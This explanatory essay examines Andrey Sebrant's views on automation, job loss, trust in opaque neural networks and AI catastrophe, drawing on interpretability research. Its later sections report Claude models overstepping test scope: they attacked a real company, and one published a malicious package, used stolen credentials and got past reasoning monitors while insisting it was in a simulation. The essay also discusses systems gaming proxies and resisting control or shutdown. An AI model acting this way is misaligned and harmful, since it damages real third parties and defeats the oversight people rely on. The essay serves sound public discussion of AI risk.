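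Russia's history also complicates this story. Soviet collectivisation in the 1930s drove millions of peasants off their land, and the famine that came with it killed millions. Government policy caused this, not tractors, and Sebrant was speaking about developed countries and technology. Still, how people leave an occupation matters at least as much as how their grandchildren fare.

The speed of the change also affects who has to adjust. When an occupation shrinks over several generations, much of the adjustment happens because children choose other work. Sebrant relied on this when he said the shops would not vanish overnight. His 2017 advice assumed instead that occupations would come and go within one working life, in which case adults have to adjust.

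### Replacement by colleagues

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Sebrant told the students and developers at the ITMO meetup that every high-tech company he visited still employed people. He said some workers were replaced, "not by robots, but by their own teammates" who had been a little quicker to master new technology. His one rule for staying in demand was to adapt quickly.

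In 2018 he had described robots replacing operators, and now he described workers replacing one another. The audience may explain some of the difference, since he was now speaking to future programmers about high-tech firms, not about call centres. The two descriptions can also fit the same event. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which an AI assistant helped customer-support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour. At that rate, 87 people can do what used to take 100. If the workload also grows by 15%, the firm still needs all 100. If it doesn't grow and the firm dismisses the 13 slowest, they could be said to have lost their jobs either to their colleagues or to the software.

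The same study found that less experienced workers gained the most from the assistant. This complicates Sebrant's picture, because a tool that helps weaker workers most will narrow the gap between colleagues. But his claim was about people who learn new tools quickly, and they may not be the most experienced.

Larger studies from 2026, which Punongbayan also summarises, give only indirect evidence. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and changes in US employment, and the International Labour Organization concluded that large-scale job losses were still limited. Both findings fit Sebrant's remark that companies still employ people. However, a Stanford study of American payrolls through June 2026 found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen behind that of their peers in other occupations, mainly because employers were hiring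 fewer of them. The researchers did not claim that AI was the cause.

None of these studies compared fast and slow adopters in the same team, so they can't confirm or refute what Sebrant said. The Stanford result does point to a group his remark leaves out, young people who never get hired. They have no teammates to compete with, and learning the tools quickly helps them only if somebody gives them a first job. Many of the students at the meetup would soon be looking for one.

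## Trust, control and the fear of AI

One of Sebrant's rules for surviving in the job market was to have the courage to delegate tasks to machines. He thought people lacked this courage mainly for psychological reasons, and ITMO.NEWS reported in 2017 that he explained the slow spread of robots the same way. He gave his fullest defence of trusting machines in early 2018, when an interviewer pointed out that specialists often couldn't explain what their own neural networks produced.

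### A search query as 300 numbers

An interviewer from ITMO.NEWS asked Sebrant whether it was impossible to explain how neural networks work, since people distrusted such black boxes, especially in medicine. Sebrant replied that the networks would become even more complex and that the distrust was "a psychological issue". He gave the example of Korolev, a 2017 version of Yandex's search engine. Korolev turns each query into a semantic vector, a list of 300 numbers that represents its meaning.

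Three numbers are enough to show the idea. Suppose a network gives these invented vectors to three queries:

- "fix a bicycle tyre": (3, 4, 0)
- "repair a flat on a bike": (4, 3, 0)
- "borscht recipe": (0, 0, 5)

Cosine similarity, a common way to compare two vectors, multiplies their matching numbers, adds up the results, and divides by the product of their lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 5 for all three vectors. The two bicycle queries score (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, although they share hardly any words. Comparing the first bicycle query with the soup gives (3×0 + 4×0 + 0×5) / 25 = 0. The method is the same for vectors of 300 numbers.

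Sebrant said people can't follow this because nobody can picture even a five-dimensional space, and because none of the 300 axes stands for anything with a name in human language. The first reason matters less than he suggested. A medical file with 300 measurements is also a point in a 300-dimensional space, but a doctor can read it because every measurement has a label.

The main obstacle is that the axes have no names, and the arithmetic helps explain why. Turning the two bicycle vectors by 45 degrees around the third axis makes them roughly (−0.71, 4.95, 0) and (0.71, 4.95, 0). Every nonzero number has changed, but the similarity is still 0.96. A network that learns only which queries belong together can therefore end up with any of countless sets of axes, and nothing in its training favors the ones that match human words.

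### The smartphone comparison

Sebrant told the interviewer that a smartphone is a black box too. At his lecture, he had asked the audience whether they understood an electron's wave function, the mathematical description of its state that physicists use to explain how the phone's chips work. He said that very few people do, and that the rest are happy as long as the phone works.

Phone users don't need to know the physics because other people know it. Engineers can predict how a transistor will behave before a factory makes it, and if a batch of phones overheats, they can usually find out why. Even the people who built a neural network may not know why it behaves as it does. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, explained in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) that its researchers understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly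 but did not know why it produced the behavior they saw. This made faults hard to diagnose and fix.

Aspirin would have been a better example for Sebrant. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and nobody knew how it worked until the 1970s. Doctors trusted it because they had seen it help their patients, and a neural network can earn trust in a similar way. But experience with a black box is a good guide only to cases like the ones people have already seen. Doctors didn't connect aspirin with Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness in children, until about 1980.

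The interviewer had also asked about medicine, but Sebrant answered with the example of web search, which he called more trivial. A patient with a wrong diagnosis has a much better reason to ask for an explanation than a user who loses a few seconds to a bad search result.

### What researchers can now explain

Sebrant conceded that Yandex could explain why a particular query produced a particular result, but said it would take "some year of work". Nobody would spend that long explaining an ordinary search, but a hospital or a court might after a serious mistake.

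Interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, has made a lot of progress since then. For years, many researchers thought that individual neurons made little sense on their own. A well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks have too few neurons, so they pack unrelated concepts into the same ones. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence and that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in very large models. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis.

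Some of the support comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study of what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a small language model fires on two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the word "John" for both. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

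Sebrant was right that networks would become more complex, and being able to read their parts doesn't mean that anyone can explain the whole. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested how many neurons one model needs for each token. Keeping only the strongest 7.8% in the tested parts of the model raised its prediction error by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), then tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error for each. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but about twenty times as many in total.

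Two leading interpretability teams have also lowered their ambitions. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team used to aim at fully understanding how neural networks work and now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey's reasons include that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less by reading what they write, and that Anthropic needs to find out why its models sometimes misbehave. The developers themselves want these explanations, so Sebrant can't attribute the demand to a public that finds the technology strange.

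### Kahneman and the demand for perfection

Sebrant told ITMO.NEWS about a conversation a few weeks earlier with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel memorial prize in economics. According to Sebrant, Kahneman thought that the people who protest most against machines making important decisions actually treat them as gods, expecting absolute accuracy and quick solutions to problems that people have struggled with for decades. Sebrant also blamed journalists for treating every fault in a machine as "a world-shaking event". Sebrant's account of the conversation fits Kahneman's books, which argue that simple formulas often judge better than experts do.

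This is a good argument against anyone who rejects a machine merely because it makes mistakes. Suppose doctors miss 10 tumours in every 100 and a machine misses 6. A hospital that turns the machine down because it isn't perfect will miss 4 more tumours in every 100.

But people can doubt the machine without expecting it to be perfect. Different doctors make different mistakes, so a second opinion often helps. If a thousand hospitals use the same program, it will tend to miss the same kind of tumour in all of them, and running it again won't help. And because the figure of 6 comes from past patients, it may be too low for a hospital with a different scanner or older patients.

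### The manager's approved list

Sebrant gave the students at the winter school an example of how companies waste good systems. A team builds a machine-learning system and proves that it works very well. Then the boss announces that the system may choose only from a list of decisions "personally approved by me". Sebrant asked what the point of building it was, since the company had wasted the money it spent on training, hardware and programmers.

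Such a list can exclude good options. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times, and some commentators first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. A list of moves approved by Go masters would probably have excluded that move.

Still, "waste" is too strong a word for most businesses. If a shop has 500 possible discounts and its manager has approved 20, the system can still pick the best of the 20 for each of a million customers, which no manager could do by hand. The company loses only the difference between the best approved discount and the best of all 500. In return, it avoids discounts that are illegal or would infuriate regular customers. If the system does well, the manager can approve more.

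Limits like this are more valuable when nobody knows a system's faults yet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The testers also hadn't specified which systems the models could attack.

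One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, worked out that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise and attacked it, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers reran parts of the test and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. A list of approved targets would probably have helped, and Anthropic believes cutting off the internet, as the testers had intended, would have prevented all four incidents.

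Sebrant's example is different because the team had already proved that its system worked. When a business system makes one kind of decision thousands of times and the company can check the results, it may soon be reasonable to let it run without supervision. Anthropic had also tested its models, but the tests did not reveal misbehavior this serious. It had never tested them on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. An agent that can write programs and open accounts will encounter far more situations than anyone can test in advance.

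According to ITMO.NEWS, Sebrant's 2017 rules also called for the wisdom to see which tasks suit machines and which suit people. But the same report dismisses the idea that humans are the masters of machines, on the grounds that people can't comprehend the amount of data around them. That is a weak reason, since managers often direct specialists who know far more than they do.

He also seems to have expected less supervision in general. In the interview from about 2021, ITMO.NEWS reported, the interviewer mentioned his podcast prediction that technology would get rid of minor managers who only monitor other people's work. The interviewer, a historian, objected that supervisors had survived every technological revolution since the wheel, and Sebrant answered only that society always changes. AI development, at least, now requires more monitoring. Anthropic runs automatic monitors that can block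 its models' actions and has let outside evaluators work inside the company.

### Enslavement, trolleys and stopping technology

Sebrant said much less about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. In the 2017 talk, as ITMO.NEWS paraphrased it, he said that people keep talking about AI enslaving humankind without noticing that they use AI every day. Search engines and spam filters run on it. When someone pays by card, many self-learning systems run before the words "payment approved" appear, and electronic payment would collapse without these systems.

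The examples are accurate and a fair answer to people who think of AI as something alien that hasn't arrived yet. They don't show that more capable systems will be safe. A fraud filter can approve or refuse a payment, but it can't write software or contact anyone. The payments example could even add to people's fears, because if the payment system would collapse without AI, nobody can easily switch the AI off.

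By about 2021, questions about robots enslaving humanity and about the trolley problem bored Sebrant, and he didn't answer either in the interview. His boredom is understandable, but it isn't an argument against them. Both are easier to dismiss than the concern many AI researchers take most seriously, because the first assumes a machine that wants to rule and the second depends on a rare traffic accident.

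In the same interview, Sebrant also spoke about people who want to stop technology, though he wasn't talking about AI. He told ITMO.NEWS that he had heard respected intellectuals at several Western conferences call for stopping things like Facebook, Google and programming in general, because otherwise society would change forever. "Well, they are right," he said. He thought these people wanted to preserve their society no matter what, although it no longer suited the economy. It reminded him of the Soviet institute where he used to hear that communism was the pinnacle of human development.

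Sebrant may well have been right about the motives of the people he met, but people with selfish or nostalgic motives can still be right about a danger. He also argued that society has always changed and never rolled back. As with his example of peasants who moved to the cities, this reasoning holds only if people survive the change and can adapt to it, which someone worried about a catastrophe doubts.

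He added that nobody can know what will come next, just as no thinker under feudalism could have described developed capitalism. This seems to conflict with his 2017 claim that people at technology companies can foresee the future, although he may have been talking about projects then and whole societies here. It is also not reassuring, because it implies that nobody can know the future will be safe.

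A brief search found nothing from Sebrant on AI safety, regulation or pauses since 2023, so he may think differently now.

### Aims that nobody intended

None of Sebrant's recorded remarks deals with the possibility that a capable system might pursue aims nobody meant to give it. The search signal he described to RIAC shows how this can start. Yandex wanted helpful pages, but it measured whether people came back to the list of results. A system that aimed only to keep them from coming back might also promote a page of gossip that made them forget what they were looking for. Engineers can notice and correct that, but they would have a harder time with a system that could act on its own and had learned to behave well whenever they were checking.

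Such a system might resist control without hating anyone, simply because control got in the way of its aim. Whatever that aim was, the system could usually achieve more with extra money and computing power, and it would achieve nothing if somebody switched it off. People already had this concern when Sebrant gave his 2017 talk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who is now chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that he was working on AI's risks by 2016.

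The most serious of Anthropic's four incidents has some of these features. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. It needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email service and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

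The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Researchers later reran the test from various points with clearer evidence. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it carried on in much the same way and stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. A type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. This is a much more serious kind of black box than the one in Sebrant's smartphone, because the system supplies a misleading explanation.

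In this incident, the model pursued a goal that people had given it, not one of its own, but it used means they would have forbidden. The testers had asked for a cyberattack and turned off the usual safeguards. Anthropic found no sign that the model had other goals or tried to escape oversight. In a simulation of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, so Anthropic has reduced the problem but not solved it.

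### A developer slows its own work

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. No incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). After training each model that advances the field, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable.

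Amodei wants to develop AI more slowly because he thinks its risks depend on how carefully companies build it. This is hard to fit into Sebrant's picture of people defending the society they know, since Amodei also expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine and science and calls stopping or pausing its development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Others, who also aren't defending the old order, want to go much further. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiating an international slowdown with China. This is because Lifland doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align an AI far more capable than people, and thinks making the risk very small will take many years.

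The delay may also matter less than it seems. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Amodei also has commercial interests, and the rules he proposes would bind his competitors as well as his own company. But anyone who accepts Sebrant's claim that insiders forecast better has to take Amodei's warning seriously.
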